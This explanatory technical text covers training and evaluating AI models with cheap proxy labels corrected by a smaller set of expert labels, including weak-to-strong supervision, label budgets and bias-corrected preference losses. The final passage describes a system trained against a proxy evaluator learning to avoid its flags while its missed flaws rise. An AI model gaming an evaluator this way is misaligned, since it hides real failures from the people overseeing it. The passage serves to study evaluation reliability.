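Even so, the trained model, or student, can end up better than its supervisor, because it may be unable to reproduce some of the supervisor's mistakes. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, work this out for squared error and simple linear students:

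supervisor's error = part the student can learn + part it can't

student's error = part the student can learn + error it would make even with perfect labels

The student therefore beats its supervisor if the part of the supervisor's error that it can't learn is larger than the error it would make with perfect labels. Suppose two supervisors each have an error of 5, and the student would have an error of 2 with perfect labels. If the student can learn 1 unit of the first supervisor's error and 4 units of the second's, it has an error of 3 when trained by the first and 6 when trained by the second.

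So a supervisor's accuracy doesn't determine how useful its labels are for training. Li and Cai also prove that unlabelled data isn't always enough to identify the better supervisor for a given student. A small set of accurate labels is enough, and the number needed depends mainly on how many supervisors are being compared, not on the size of the student.

Pretrained language models are a favourable case for cheap labels. Mallen and Belrose often saw a model answer new, unrelated questions fairly well after training on a few dozen or a few hundred examples. That is too few to teach a subject, so the model must have learned much of it during pretraining. The labels only had to bring out that knowledge, and rough labels can be good enough for this.

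### Weak-to-strong generalisation

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested how well large models learn from rough labels by having small models supervise them. The small models stood in for people, who may one day have to supervise AI systems much smarter than themselves (OpenAI, *Weak-to-strong generalization*, 2023).

The experiment needs three models. The supervisor is a small model trained on the task. The student is a large model trained on the supervisor's labels. The ceiling is a copy of the large model trained on the true labels. The result is the share of the gap that the student closes:

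gap recovered = (student − supervisor)/(ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling 90% and the student 75%, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. GPT-4 recovered roughly that share when it learned language tasks from a model at the level of GPT-2. With an extra training term that encouraged confident predictions, it came close to GPT-3.5's level. Results were much poorer for reward models. When the research group EleutherAI tried several modifications of the method, only the confidence term showed possible signs of a consistent benefit.

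The number of weak labels also matters. In a small experiment in *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025), a student trained on 75 weak labels memorised them and was about as accurate as its supervisor. With 2,000 labels, it became more accurate than the supervisor. With 20,000, it did so early in training but got worse when training went on too long.

### When to buy both kinds

None of these students received any accurate labels. Mallen and Belrose asked how many accurate labels to buy. They priced an accurate label at $1 and a weak label at 10 cents. The dollars are fictional, so a budget of $256 means the price of 256 accurate labels.

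The experiments used yes-or-no versions of standard language tests, such as judging whether an answer to a science question is correct. A small model, Qwen-1.5 0.5B, supplied the weak labels. The student, Llama-3 8B, trained first on weak labels and then on accurate labels for different items. Each stage ended when the student stopped improving on validation items, whose labels also came out of the budget.

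Averaged over five tests, the best plan depended on the budget as follows:

- **Up to $64:** buy only weak labels.
- **From $256 to $512:** buy both.
- **From about $1,024:** buy only accurate labels.

At first, weak labels are the better buy, because ten of them improve the student model more than one accurate label does. Once the student has learned most of what it can from weak labels, the next dollar is better spent on accurate ones. When the budget is large enough to train the student fully on accurate labels, weak labels are no longer worth buying.

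The running example had a similar switch, at about $5,770, when the evaluator could buy only one kind of label. Double sampling avoids the switch by correcting the proxy's bias. Ordinary training doesn't correct that bias, although researchers have proposed training losses that do.

The next table shows the best accuracy for each budget on three of the tests. The second column gives the best mixture for the basic method.

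| Budget | Share of labels that were weak | Basic method | With two examples in the prompt | With uncertainty sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | 100% | 60% | 63% | 60% |
| $65 | 100% | 70% | 75% | 70% |
| $257 | 90% | 77% | 77% | 79% |
| $1,025 | 30% | 82% | 84% | 82% |
| $4,097 | 0% | 87% | 88% | 87% |

The shares refer to labels, not money. With a budget of $257, the best purchase was roughly 1,200 weak labels and 135 accurate ones, with the money split about evenly between the two. With $1,025, only about 4% of the money went to weak labels.

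Most of these accuracies varied by one to three points between repeated runs, so the small differences may be noise. The exact split also seems to matter little near the upper threshold. At $1,025, uncertainty sampling was most accurate when 90% of the labels were weak, but even then it was no more accurate than the basic method with 30% weak labels.

Adding two labelled examples to every prompt raised accuracy by up to five points, probably because they made the task clearer. Weak labels in the prompt worked about as well as accurate ones, although the quality of the training labels mattered a great deal. Using examples in the prompt without any training gave 58% accuracy, which was the best option with a $5 budget, but spending more didn't improve it.

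Uncertainty sampling buys accurate labels for the items where the student's predictions are closest to 50:50 after the weak stage of training. It helped only at a budget of $257, near the lower end of the range where mixtures work best. It also requires annotators to wait until the weak stage has finished.

Changing the price of a weak label had little effect on the overall pattern. When a larger model supplied better weak labels, weak labels alone did well and there was less to gain from a mixture.

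### Larger models and harder tasks

Larger models need fewer accurate labels. Mallen and Belrose repeated the experiment on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, with weak labels that were 70% accurate. Training on 256 or even 1,024 accurate labels didn't reliably draw out Llama-3 8B's knowledge, but it drew out most of Llama-3 70B's. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% accuracy with about ten accurate labels, the minimum for OpenAI's training service, so weak labels weren't worth buying for that model at any budget.

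The thresholds therefore probably fall as models grow. But GPT-4o-mini isn't a clean comparison, because its earlier training may have made MMLU especially easy, and OpenAI's service may train models differently.

The dollar figures shouldn't be carried over to other tasks either. Most of the knowledge in these tests is common in the text that language models learn from, so rough labels could bring out a lot. An expert looking for an unfamiliar kind of security flaw may have to teach the model something new. The weak labels also came from a model trained on 8,000 accurate labels, which the budget didn't include. Leaving them out is reasonable if a cheap judge already exists, but at $1 each they would have cost more than the largest budget in the table. Mallen and Belrose also note that they didn't test writing tasks, reinforcement learning, or tasks that require more than 99% accuracy.

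### What later experiments add

Some later results fit the same pattern. *LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification* (2026) trained four models to classify tweets. With 1,497 labels, the models scored 2.9–3.3 points higher when the labels came from humans than when they came from a language model. With 7.6 times as many language-model labels, the gap shrank to 1.1–2.3 points. The language model's labelling cost less than 70 cents in total, including a test to choose the best labeller.

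Accurate labels can also help a developer decide which weak labels to trust. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) used MMLU questions with known answers to train a small network to predict from a weak model's internal activations whether its answer was right. They then used the network to pick the most reliable weak labels on five other tests.

In one case, the supervisor was OLMo2-1B, which answered only 43% of the questions correctly, and the student was OLMo2-13B. Randomly chosen weak labels raised the student's accuracy from 73.8% to 74.7%. The selected labels raised it to 80.9%, close to the 81.2% from an equal number of true labels. Across eight students, the selected labels did about as well as true labels for five, better for one and worse for two. The benefit was smaller in mathematics, where Qwen3-8B solved 26.0% of problems after training on unselected labels,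 26.6% after training on selected labels and 27.4% after training on true labels.

The comparison doesn't count the labels used to train the network, and the network worked poorly on a different type of task. The method is therefore most attractive to a developer who already has accurate labels for a similar task.

Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, compared human and synthetic preference data at equal cost. The synthetic data consisted of AI-written conversations with AI verdicts. They priced a human comparison at $1.30 and a synthetic one at one or two cents. They then trained three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to give helpful answers or to summarise texts.

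At budgets up to $1,000, synthetic data did at least as well as human data on helpfulness. Most of the improvement came from the first few hundred dollars, after which results levelled off or got worse. With $13,000 of human comparisons, two of the three models became more helpful than with any amount of synthetic data. For summaries, human data did worse than synthetic data at every budget tested.

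Banerjee and colleagues divided $13,000 between the two sources in several ways, and on average no mixture clearly beat the better source alone. This resembles Mallen and Belrose's results at their smallest and largest budgets. On summarization, mixtures did worse than either source alone. When a model judge compared Llama-3.1-8B's summaries with reference summaries, Llama's won 52% to 56% of the time after training on mixtures, 59% after training on human data alone, and 72% after training on a much cheaper set of synthetic data.

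A mixture could still be useful at smaller budgets. The $13,000 would have bought 10,000 human comparisons, and with enough money for that many accurate labels, Mallen and Belrose wouldn't have bought weak ones either. The order of training may also matter. Mallen and Belrose trained on the accurate labels last, so those labels could override what the model had learned from the weak ones, while Banerjee and colleagues combined their two sources in a single run. Those two sources also had different conversations and answers, as well as different judges.

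Human comparisons aren't necessarily expert labels. One of the human datasets came from votes on Reddit comments, and training on it made all three models worse. Even a decent dataset can make a model worse if it is too small. On summaries, Qwen-2.5-7B's win rate fell from 41% to 20% after training on 230 human comparisons, and it took about 6,000 to return to 41%.

About 99% of the synthetic data's cost came from having a model judge every pair 32 times. A single vote matched the majority about 90% of the time on average, so using one vote per pair would have cut the cost by more than 95%, but made the labels somewhat noisier.

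A developer who doesn't know which regime applies could try several splits on a small model first. *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (2026) supports this for a related choice, dividing a budget between example answers and feedback for reinforcement learning. A wide range of splits came close to the best result, the range widened as models grew, and splits that worked on small models also worked on large ones. When the split is between cheap labels and accurate ones, a small model may exaggerate the value of the cheap labels, because larger models need fewer accurate labels.

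### Human checks on millions of comparisons

Buying more cheap labels doesn't help much if nobody checks them. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million comparisons from public datasets to train reward models. In a test with an early version of the data, adding 12 million unchecked comparisons to their small, carefully filtered starting set gave no improvement.

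Their solution was to use human labels to guide the cheap ones. The first stage repeated these steps eight times:

1. People label some comparisons under strict rules. They may use search engines and AI assistants, but they have to make the final decision themselves.
2. The researchers train a reward model on comparisons labelled by language models and test it on the human-labelled ones.
3. For each human-labelled comparison, they retrieve similar comparisons from the unchecked pool. They take eight if the reward model chose the wrong answer, and fewer the more confident it was in the right one.
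4. Language models label the new comparisons, with similar human-labelled ones in the prompt as examples.

This produced about a million comparisons. The second stage used no human labelling. The researchers checked the remaining data with several language models, the best reward model from the first stage, and a reward model trained only on human labels. They kept 26 million comparisons in all.

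They tested the first round separately to see which parts helped. Filtering extra data with language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which could be chance. Filtering by people raised it by 2.3 points. Including human-labelled examples in the language models' prompts raised the score by 0.9 points compared with leaving them out, at almost no extra cost.

How people did the labelling also made a big difference:

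| What the annotators had | Gain in average score (points) |
|---|---|
| The conversation and the two answers | 0.4 |
| Also notes on what a good answer needs | 1.1 |
| Also the full rules, search engines and AI assistants | 3.2 |

Each row used a different set of comparisons, and reward models trained on those sets had already differed by up to 0.6 points. The gain of 0.4 could therefore be due to chance, but the gain of 3.2 is too large to explain that way. Quick, unaided human judgments may be barely better than a model's, so a developer who pays for human labels should also pay for the time and tools people need to label well.

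The final reward model, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion. An early version overtook that model after training on 290,000 comparisons, or 1.8% of its data. The results show that human checks helped, but the main text doesn't give the number or price of the human labels, so we can't tell whether the developers bought the right number.

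### Sending doubtful comparisons to people

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, tried to find the cheap labels that were probably wrong and have people correct those. GPT-4o first labelled every comparison, and the researchers trained a reward model on those labels. If most labels are right, the reward model learns the general pattern and fits labels that contradict it poorly, so they sorted the comparisons by how far the reward model scored GPT-4o's preferred response above the other one.

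They kept the labels with the strongest agreement and reversed those with the strongest disagreement, both without human review. People labelled comparisons next to the reversed ones, where errors were still common. They then trained the next reward model on the trusted labels and the human labels, repeating each human label four times, and left out many of the doubtful comparisons in between. After several rounds on a quarter of the data, they used the final reward model to label the whole dataset.

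People labelled 6% of Anthropic's conversation data, or nearly 10,000 comparisons, and 7% of a set of Reddit summaries. On the conversations, the share of comparisons judged correctly rose from 74.7% for GPT-4o to 89.6% for the reward model. On the summaries, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0%. The researchers then used each set of labels to train a language model and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare its answers with those from before this training:

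| Labels used for training | Win rate, conversations | Win rate, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with randomly chosen human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All human | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The figures of 6% and 7% are probably too optimistic, because Xu and colleagues altered the "human" labels before the experiments. They trained another reward model on all the human labels and reversed those that didn't match its predictions, which were 25% of the labels for the conversations and 20% for the summaries. They did this because both datasets contain many mistakes, and models trained on the altered labels did win more often. But labels that match one reward model's predictions are easier for another to predict. Altering the labels this way also required a human label for every comparison.

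The choice of comparisons explains only part of the gain. In a test on the conversations with the weaker GPT-4o mini, accuracy rose from 75.0% to 75.7% after five rounds without human labels. Adding human labels, but not repeating them or leaving out doubtful comparisons, gave 75.8%. Doing all three gave 87.7%. A few human labels had almost no effect when mixed into a much larger number of uncorrected ones. This may also be why the randomly chosen human labels helped so little, since the researchers gave them no extra weight.

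*Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* uses a fast reward model for most answers during reinforcement learning and escalates the doubtful ones to a slower, more expensive model judge.

*Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (2025) presents a method for labeling a dataset so that its error rate is very likely to stay below a chosen limit. Experts label the items where a model is least certain, and the model labels the rest. The developer can control how many labels are wrong, but not which ones. If the errors follow a pattern that a model trained on the labels can learn, a low error rate can do more harm than a higher rate of random errors.

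## Can the bias correction be built into training?

Instead of finding and relabelling a proxy's mistakes, a developer can correct for them in the training loss, the number that training tries to make as small as possible. The correction works as it does for an average. The developer computes the loss on the proxy labels for all N items, then adds the difference between the expert-label loss and the proxy-label loss on the n random items that have both:

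corrected loss = average of ℓ(G) over N items + average of [ℓ(H) − ℓ(G)] over n items

Here ℓ(G) is the model's loss on an item when the proxy's label is treated as correct, and ℓ(H) is its loss when the expert's label is. Zhu, Ding and colleagues proposed this training loss in *Doubly Robust Self-Training* (2023) for image classification and for detecting objects around self-driving cars. They show that if the model is a single number and ℓ is squared error, the value that minimizes the training loss is the prediction-powered estimate of the average.

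An ordinary mixture of labels also replaces some proxy labels with expert ones, but it counts each replacement only once. With 180 expert labels among 2,000 items, the mixture removes 9% of the proxy's bias on average. The corrected loss multiplies each replacement by N/n, here 2,000/180 or about 11, to account for the items the expert didn't label.

### Why the gradient is right on average

Training repeatedly computes the gradient, which shows how the loss changes with each parameter, and moves the parameters the opposite way. Writing ∇ for the gradient, the proxy terms cancel as they did for an average:

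E[gradient of corrected loss] = E[∇ℓ(G)] + E[∇ℓ(H)] − E[∇ℓ(G)] = E[∇ℓ(H)]

Suppose a model has to predict whether three outputs are flawed, and currently gives each a 50% chance. It has one parameter, a score that raises or lowers all three predictions together. With the usual log loss, each output's gradient is the prediction minus the label:

| | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Average gradient |
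|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert label | 1 | 0 | 0 | |
| Proxy label | 1 | 1 | 0 | |
| Gradient, expert label | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| Gradient, proxy label | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.17 |

Training on the expert labels would lower the score, but training on the proxy labels would raise it. Suppose an expert labels only one of the three outputs, chosen at random. If it is output 1 or 3, the expert and proxy agree, so the corrected gradient stays at −0.17. If it is output 2, the correction adds 1 and the gradient becomes 0.83. The average over the three possibilities is 0.17, the same as with expert labels on all three outputs, but in two of the three cases the step raises the score instead of lowering it.

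### Correcting preference data

When people prefer answer A to answer B, direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses this loss:

loss = −log σ(m), where m = β × [log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − log(π(B)/π₀(B))]

π is the probability of an answer under the model in training, π₀ is its probability under the original model, and β controls how closely the new model stays to the original. If training doubles A's probability and halves B's, the bracket is log 4, or 1.39. With β at 0.1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.63.

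Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, put the correction into this loss. They also handle a complication that doesn't arise when the expert labels a random part of the same pool. The human comparisons may come from an old dataset, while the AI judge compares fresh answers from the current model. The judge's errors on the old answers may then differ from its errors on the new ones. Their method, DB-DPO, therefore weights each human-labelled pair:

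weight = (chance of A from the new source/chance of A from the old source) × (the same ratio for B)

If the new source is twice as likely as the old one to produce each of a pair's two answers, the pair gets a weight of four. In practice, the weights are estimated with a classifier trained to predict each pair's source.

A second method, DIPO, doesn't assume the Bradley–Terry model. It builds on identity preference optimisation, which maximises how often the model's answers would beat the original model's, minus a penalty for moving away from the original. At each step, DIPO generates new answers, averages the AI judge's verdicts on them, and adds the weighted average of human minus AI verdicts on the old pairs. This again applies double sampling, now to a win rate that changes as the model learns.

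The theory requires both sources to use the same kinds of prompts, and the old source must be able to produce any pair that the new one produces. DB-DPO also needs human choices to follow the Bradley–Terry model. Under some further conditions, the reward lost compared with the best model is at most of the order of:

√(v/N) + √(v × d/n) + √d × (error in the weights)

Here N is the number of AI-labelled pairs, n is the number of human-labelled pairs, v measures how flexible the model is, and d is how often the judge and human disagree. When the judge rarely disagrees with the human, the human labels have less to correct. The last term vanishes if the two sources are known exactly, but more labels won't remove it unless they also improve the weights. DIPO's strongest result covers estimating a fixed model's win rate, not training.

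Xia and colleagues tested both methods with judges that they had deliberately biased toward the first answer, longer answers or the judge's own style. These judges agreed with the target labels only 63% to 67% of the time. By default, 20% of the labels were target labels. These played the part of human labels but came from models, a sentiment classifier for film reviews and Claude Haiku 5.5 for summaries and dialogue. The table gives win rates according to the same models:

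| Task | DPO, uncorrected mixture | DB-DPO | DPO, all target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 83.1% | 86.8% | 89.9% |
| Summaries | 71.8% | 74.6% | 81.6% |
| Dialogue | 57.0% | 59.7% | 64.5% |

DB-DPO closed between 29% and 55% of the gap to training on target labels throughout. It also scored higher with a separate judge, GPT-6 Luna, by 2.2 points on summaries and 1.6 on dialogue, though the second difference is within the margin of error. DIPO improved on its uncorrected counterpart when the labelling models were the judges, but showed no improvement on summaries when GPT-6 Luna was. Adding a separate term for the target labels raised DIPO's win rates further, but it also halved the effective penalty for moving away from the original model, so it isn't clear which change helped.

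The weights themselves made little difference. On summaries, they raised DB-DPO's win rate by 0.6 points compared with counting every pair equally. DIPO worked best with its weights kept within about 10% to 25% of 1, which limits noise but gives up part of the correction.

These comparisons don't include a model trained only on the 20% of target labels, so they show that correcting biased AI labels is better than mixing them in uncorrected, but not that the AI labels were worth buying.

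### Corrected DPO for image generators

Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models*, did make that comparison. Diffusion models generate images by removing noise step by step, and DPO trains them to remove it better from images that people prefer. The researchers had human labels for 1,250 of 5,000 image pairs, or 25%, and the model Qwen2.5-VL labelled the rest. They trained two image generators, SD1.5 and SDXL, on data from two sources and scored the results with PickScore, an automatic measure trained on human choices:

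| Data and generator | Human labels only (1,250) | Uncorrected mixture | Corrected loss | All human labels (5,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-a-Pic, SD1.5 | 21.76 | 21.71 | 21.91 | 21.88 |
| Pick-a-Pic, SDXL | 22.57 | 22.61 | 22.83 | 22.84 |
| HPDv2, SD1.5 | 21.61 | 21.69 | 21.71 | 21.61 |
| HPDv2, SDXL | 22.48 | 22.52 | 22.55 | 22.53 |

On Pick-a-Pic, the corrected loss clearly beat training on human labels alone or on the mixture, and it matched training with four times as many human labels. On HPDv2, its lead over the mixture was about as large as the variation between runs. Qwen agreed with people on about 93% of pairs on HPDv2, compared with 83% on Pick-a-Pic, so there was less bias to remove. The main comparison doesn't include a model trained on synthetic labels alone, so it doesn't show how much the 1,250 human labels added.

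In blind comparisons, people preferred the corrected model's images to the mixture's 54% of the time overall and 57% of the time for visual quality, not counting ties. They didn't compare the corrected model with the model trained on 1,250 human labels, so that comparison depends on automatic scores.

The researchers had also used PickScore to select clear-cut pairs for training. With a random sample of Pick-a-Pic, the corrected loss's gain over the mixture in SD1.5's PickScore fell from 0.20 to 0.06. The corrected model still had a clear advantage on ImageReward, another automatic measure, which ranked it best of four on 28.7% of prompts, compared with 23.1% for the mixture.

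### When the correction adds more noise than information

An unbiased loss can still produce a worse model than ignoring the proxy. Pham and colleagues replaced the judge's labels with random ones that were right only half the time. The corrected loss then scored 21.65, better than the mixture's 21.56 but worse than the 21.76 from ignoring the proxy. Random labels carry no information, so they only add noise to the corrected estimate.

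A tuning weight on the proxy terms reduces this problem, as it does for an average. In *Prediction-Powered Semi-Supervised Learning with Online Power Tuning*, Shoham, Dorfman and colleagues (2025) adjust the weight after every step to keep the gradients small, which also keeps their variance low. They tested this by estimating people's ages from photographs, with about 700 true labels and 16,500 labels from a model that had seen few people under 30. Training on the uncorrected mixture did worse than training on the true labels alone, while corrected training did better. In a test on Californian house prices, adjusting the weight during training worked about as well as setting it in advance.

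Even the best weight leaves some noise. With N counting all items, the variance of the corrected gradient is at least:

σ²(1 − ρ²)/n + σ²ρ²/N

This is the formula for a tuned average, except that σ² is the variance of the expert-label gradient across items and ρ is the correlation between the expert-label and proxy-label gradients. Extra proxy labels shrink only the second term.

The formula also assumes that each step uses new expert labels, but in practice training reuses them. Based on the settings that Pham and colleagues report for SD1.5, each of the 1,250 human-labelled pairs appeared about 50 times. If those pairs are unrepresentative, the same error recurs each time instead of averaging out.

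Reuse also lets a network memorise the corrected items. When expert and proxy disagree about a pair, the difference between their DPO losses is −m, where m is the margin in favour of the expert's choice. The corrected loss multiplies this difference by N/n. A network that can fit each pair separately can therefore keep lowering its loss by raising m on those few pairs, without learning anything about the others. Ordinary DPO avoids this problem because its loss can't fall below zero.

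Pham and colleagues rule this out in their proof by assuming bounded scores and a limited class of models. Zhu and colleagues found that minimising the corrected loss directly was unstable, so they phased in the correction during training. Neither group measured how much a network memorises.

There is better evidence that memorisation by the proxy weakens the correction. If a developer fits the proxy to the same human labels that the correction uses, the correction comes out too small, as it does when estimating an average. When Pham and colleagues let the image generator label its own training pairs, correcting those labels raised its PickScore by 0.05, whereas correcting Qwen's labels raised it by 0.20.

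### Accepting some bias

If the corrected gradient is very noisy, a slightly biased one may be closer to the truth. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, apply only part of the correction. With plenty of proxy labels, their best step is a weighted average:

step = a × corrected gradient + (1 − a) × proxy gradient

a = bias²/(bias² + variance of the corrected gradient)

The same formula applies to an average, such as the one in the running example. The proxy's bias there is 6 points, and with unlimited proxy labels the variance of the tuned estimate is about 0.082/n. With 180 expert labels, a is 0.89, close to full correction. With 10, it is 0.31, and the typical error falls from 9 points to 5. But the evaluator doesn't know the bias, and estimating it from ten expert labels would give a standard error of about 10 points, which is larger than the bias.

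Frankel and colleagues estimate the weights from the gradients as training goes on. In one test, they trained the last layer of a reward model on a set of preference data in which 5% of the labels were human, and another model supplied the rest. The last four columns show how often the result agreed with held-out human preferences:

| Source of proxy labels | Agreement with humans | Human labels only | Mixture | Unbiased correction | Partial correction |
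|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| GPT-2-large | 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| Untrained scorer | 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

Partial correction did best in every row, but the bottom row is hard to explain. An untrained scorer's labels contain no information about human preferences, so in theory the best weighting would exclude them. Yet adding them raised accuracy by five points over human labels alone. Some of the method's advantage may therefore come from another effect, perhaps less overfitting because of the extra labels.

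The results also vary between experiments. With 1% human labels and random errors in 20% of the proxy labels, partial correction reached 77%. In a separate test with 5% human labels and half as many errors, which should have been easier, it reached only about 68%.

The methods ranked in the same order when Frankel and colleagues trained a whole language model with DPO. With 5% human labels, accuracy on held-out preferences was 64% for human labels alone, 67% for the mixture, 69% for unbiased correction and 72% for partial correction. Partial correction also led by 1.5 to 2 points when they used reinforcement learning to train a model on school mathematics. For the DPO test, they made the proxy labels by flipping 10% of the true labels at random. Random errors do little lasting harm in training, so the test favours a method that leaves some of them uncorrected.

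### What share of the labels should come from experts?

None of these papers tests a rule for choosing the expert share. The variance formula has the same form as the one for an average, which suggests using the square-root rule with the correlation between gradients in place of the correlation between labels. With the correlation and prices of the running example, the expert would again label about 8% of the items. But the correlation changes as the model learns, the formula doesn't account for the reuse of labels, and less noisy gradients don't always produce a better model.

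The bound from Xia and colleagues gives a different answer. If we ignore the error in the weights, the bound is smallest for a given budget when n/N = r^(2/3) × d^(1/3), which is about 2% with the same prices and 10% disagreement. This kind of bound leaves out constants that could change the answer severalfold, so it can't settle the question either.

The experiments vary the expert share without holding the cost fixed. On summaries, Xia and colleagues raised the share of target labels from 5% to 10% of about 14,800 prompts, and DB-DPO's win rate rose by 3.9 points. Going from 10% to 30% took four times as many additional labels and added 2.9 points. DIPO's win rate, as judged by GPT-6 Luna, fell from 68% to 64% as the share rose from 5% to 30%. For the image generators, using 50% human labels gave PickScores no higher than using 25%. The returns to expert labels clearly diminish in some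 of these tests, but the tests don't show whether spending the same money on proxy labels would have helped more.

A developer who wants to use a corrected loss can start with the square-root rule and keep some expert labels out of training. The cheapest way to find out whether the proxy labels helped is to use these held-out labels to compare the corrected model with one trained only on the remaining expert labels.

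## When does the correction fail?

The correction is right on average if the expert labels a random sample of the outputs that matter and judges them correctly. It is precise only if the sample also contains enough of the proxy's mistakes to measure them. When one of these conditions fails, the confidence interval usually doesn't show it, because the evaluator calculates the interval from the same labels. The ceiling on savings applies even when every condition holds.

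### Checking only what the proxy flags

The correction fails when the expert checks only the outputs that the proxy flags, which is the obvious way to check a proxy. In the running example, the proxy flags 36 of every 100 outputs, and the expert would find flaws in 28 of them. An evaluator who assumes that the unflagged outputs are sound reports a failure rate of 28% instead of 30%, because the expert never sees the two flawed outputs that the proxy missed. The error is much larger if the evaluator uses the same labels in the difference estimate. On the flagged outputs, the proxy's rate is 100% and the expert's is 78%, so the correction subtracts 22 points from the proxy's overall rate of 36% and gives an estimate of 14%.

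Statisticians call this verification bias, and it also distorts estimates of the proxy's accuracy. Suppose the expert checks every flagged output and a random tenth of the others. Out of 1,000 outputs, the expert sees 280 correct flags, 80 false alarms, 2 missed flaws and 62 outputs that the proxy correctly passed. Without any correction, these labels imply a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity of 44%. The true figures are 93% and 89%, and the evaluator can recover them by counting each unflagged output that the expert checked ten times.

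That repair works because the evaluator knows that an unflagged output had a one-in-ten chance of a check. The repair is impossible if unflagged outputs had no chance of a check, or if the checks depended on something nobody recorded, such as which users complained. The evaluator can still use complaints by putting the outputs that drew them in their own stratum, with the expert reading all of those and a random sample of the rest.

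Ham and colleagues describe a study in which GPT-4 screened 50,000 emergency-department notes for biased language and people verified its detections. Verifying detections shows how many are correct, but not how many biased notes the model missed.

A model's recall can be much lower than its precision. *Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) audited a small language model that had labelled 35,618 LinkedIn job postings as remote or not. About 95% of its "remote" labels were right, judged by the text of the postings, so the model would have passed a check of the postings it flagged. But it had missed 55% of the postings that employers had marked as remote. It flagged 6.9% of all the postings as remote, while employers had marked 13.4%.

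The misses were also systematic. The model usually caught remote work mentioned at the top of a short posting but often missed a single mention in a long one. Long postings tend to be for better-paid jobs, so the missed remote jobs paid about 8% more than comparable ones that the model caught. In a regression of pay on remote status, the estimated premium for remote work was about 9% with the model's labels, compared with 15% after correction. In 200 resampled datasets of the original size, the uncorrected 95% interval never contained the true value.

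To find which errors caused the bias, Farahat removed one kind at a time. The bias remained after removing the false alarms but disappeared after removing the misses. When Farahat kept the number of misses the same but chose them at random, about two thirds of the bias disappeared, so which postings the model missed mattered more than how many.

Whether misses do more harm than false alarms depends on how many there are and whether they are random. If 3% of postings are remote and the model's errors are random, misses do more harm only when they outnumber false alarms by about 33 to 1. But if the model misses half the remote jobs, and the missed jobs differ in pay from the ones it catches by half the remote premium, a ratio of 1.4 to 1 is enough. An evaluator can find out which case applies only by reading some of the postings the model didn't flag.

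Farahat's remedy is a stratified audit, which sorts the postings into ten groups by how likely the model is to flag such a job. People read flagged and unflagged postings from every group, and the audit applies the correction within each group, as stratified PPI does. Unlike corrections based on published error rates, this one doesn't assume that the model's error rate is the same for well-paid and badly paid jobs.

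### When flaws are too rare to find

Suppose a system rarely fails, with flaws in 500 of its 100,000 outputs (0.5%). The proxy flags 1,000 outputs, including 400 of the flawed ones. The other 100 flawed outputs are among the 99,000 it didn't flag, or about one in every thousand. An expert who reads 200 unflagged outputs will find 0.2 flaws on average, and has an 82% chance of finding none.

Suppose the expert has also read all 1,000 flagged outputs and confirmed 400 flaws. If the 200 unflagged outputs contain no flaws, the estimate is 0.4%, with a calculated standard error of zero. If they contain one, it counts as 495 flaws, and the estimate is 0.9%. The estimate is unbiased because it averages to the true rate of 0.5% over many samples, but no single sample produces an estimate close to that.

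After finding nothing, an evaluator should report an upper bound instead of a zero. If a share q of the unflagged outputs is flawed, the chance of seeing no flaw in n random ones is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest q that is still reasonably compatible with the data:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If experts check 200 unflagged outputs and find no flaws, the bound on missed flaws is 1.5% of unflagged outputs, or nearly 1,500 flaws. After adding the 400 confirmed flaws, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1.9%, almost four times the true rate. That may be good enough if the rate only has to stay below 2%. To lower the bound on missed flaws to 0.1%, experts would have to check 3,000 unflagged outputs and find no flaws, which would cost $300,000 in the running example.

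The 1,200 expert labels in this design are also badly placed. The standard error is about 0.22 percentage points, slightly worse than the 0.20 from labeling 1,200 random outputs without a proxy. Most of the uncertainty comes from the unflagged outputs, so Neyman allocation would give them 87% of the labels and cut the standard error to about 0.10 points. Even then, the expert would find only one missed flaw on average, which is far too few for the usual 95% interval to be reliable.

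Having the expert read outputs where missed flaws are more common helps more. If the proxy gives graded scores, the 4,000 most suspicious unflagged outputs might contain 80 of the 100 missed flaws, and reading 200 of them would turn up about four. In Farahat's data, 1.2% of unflagged postings were remote in the group where remote work was rarest, compared with 26% in the group where it was most common. Reading 200 unflagged postings from each group would therefore find about 2 misses in the first and 52 in the second. The evaluator still has to sample the least suspicious outputs, and the 3/n bound still applies to them.

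Another option is to plant known flaws and measure how many the proxy catches. If it catches 80% of them, dividing the 400 confirmed flaws by 0.8 gives an estimated total of about 500. This assumes the proxy catches real flaws at the same rate, but real flaws that escape a judge are probably harder to spot than ones written for a test.

### When the proxy's errors change

Expert labels measure the proxy's errors on particular outputs from a particular system. An evaluator who reuses the correction after the system changes assumes that the errors stayed the same.

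Training the system against the proxy makes this unlikely. Suppose a developer rewards the system in the running example for avoiding flags. Out of 100 outputs before and after this training:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws that the proxy catches | 28 | 8 |
| Flaws that the proxy misses | 2 | 16 |
| False alarms | 8 | 2 |
| True failure rate | 30% | 24% |
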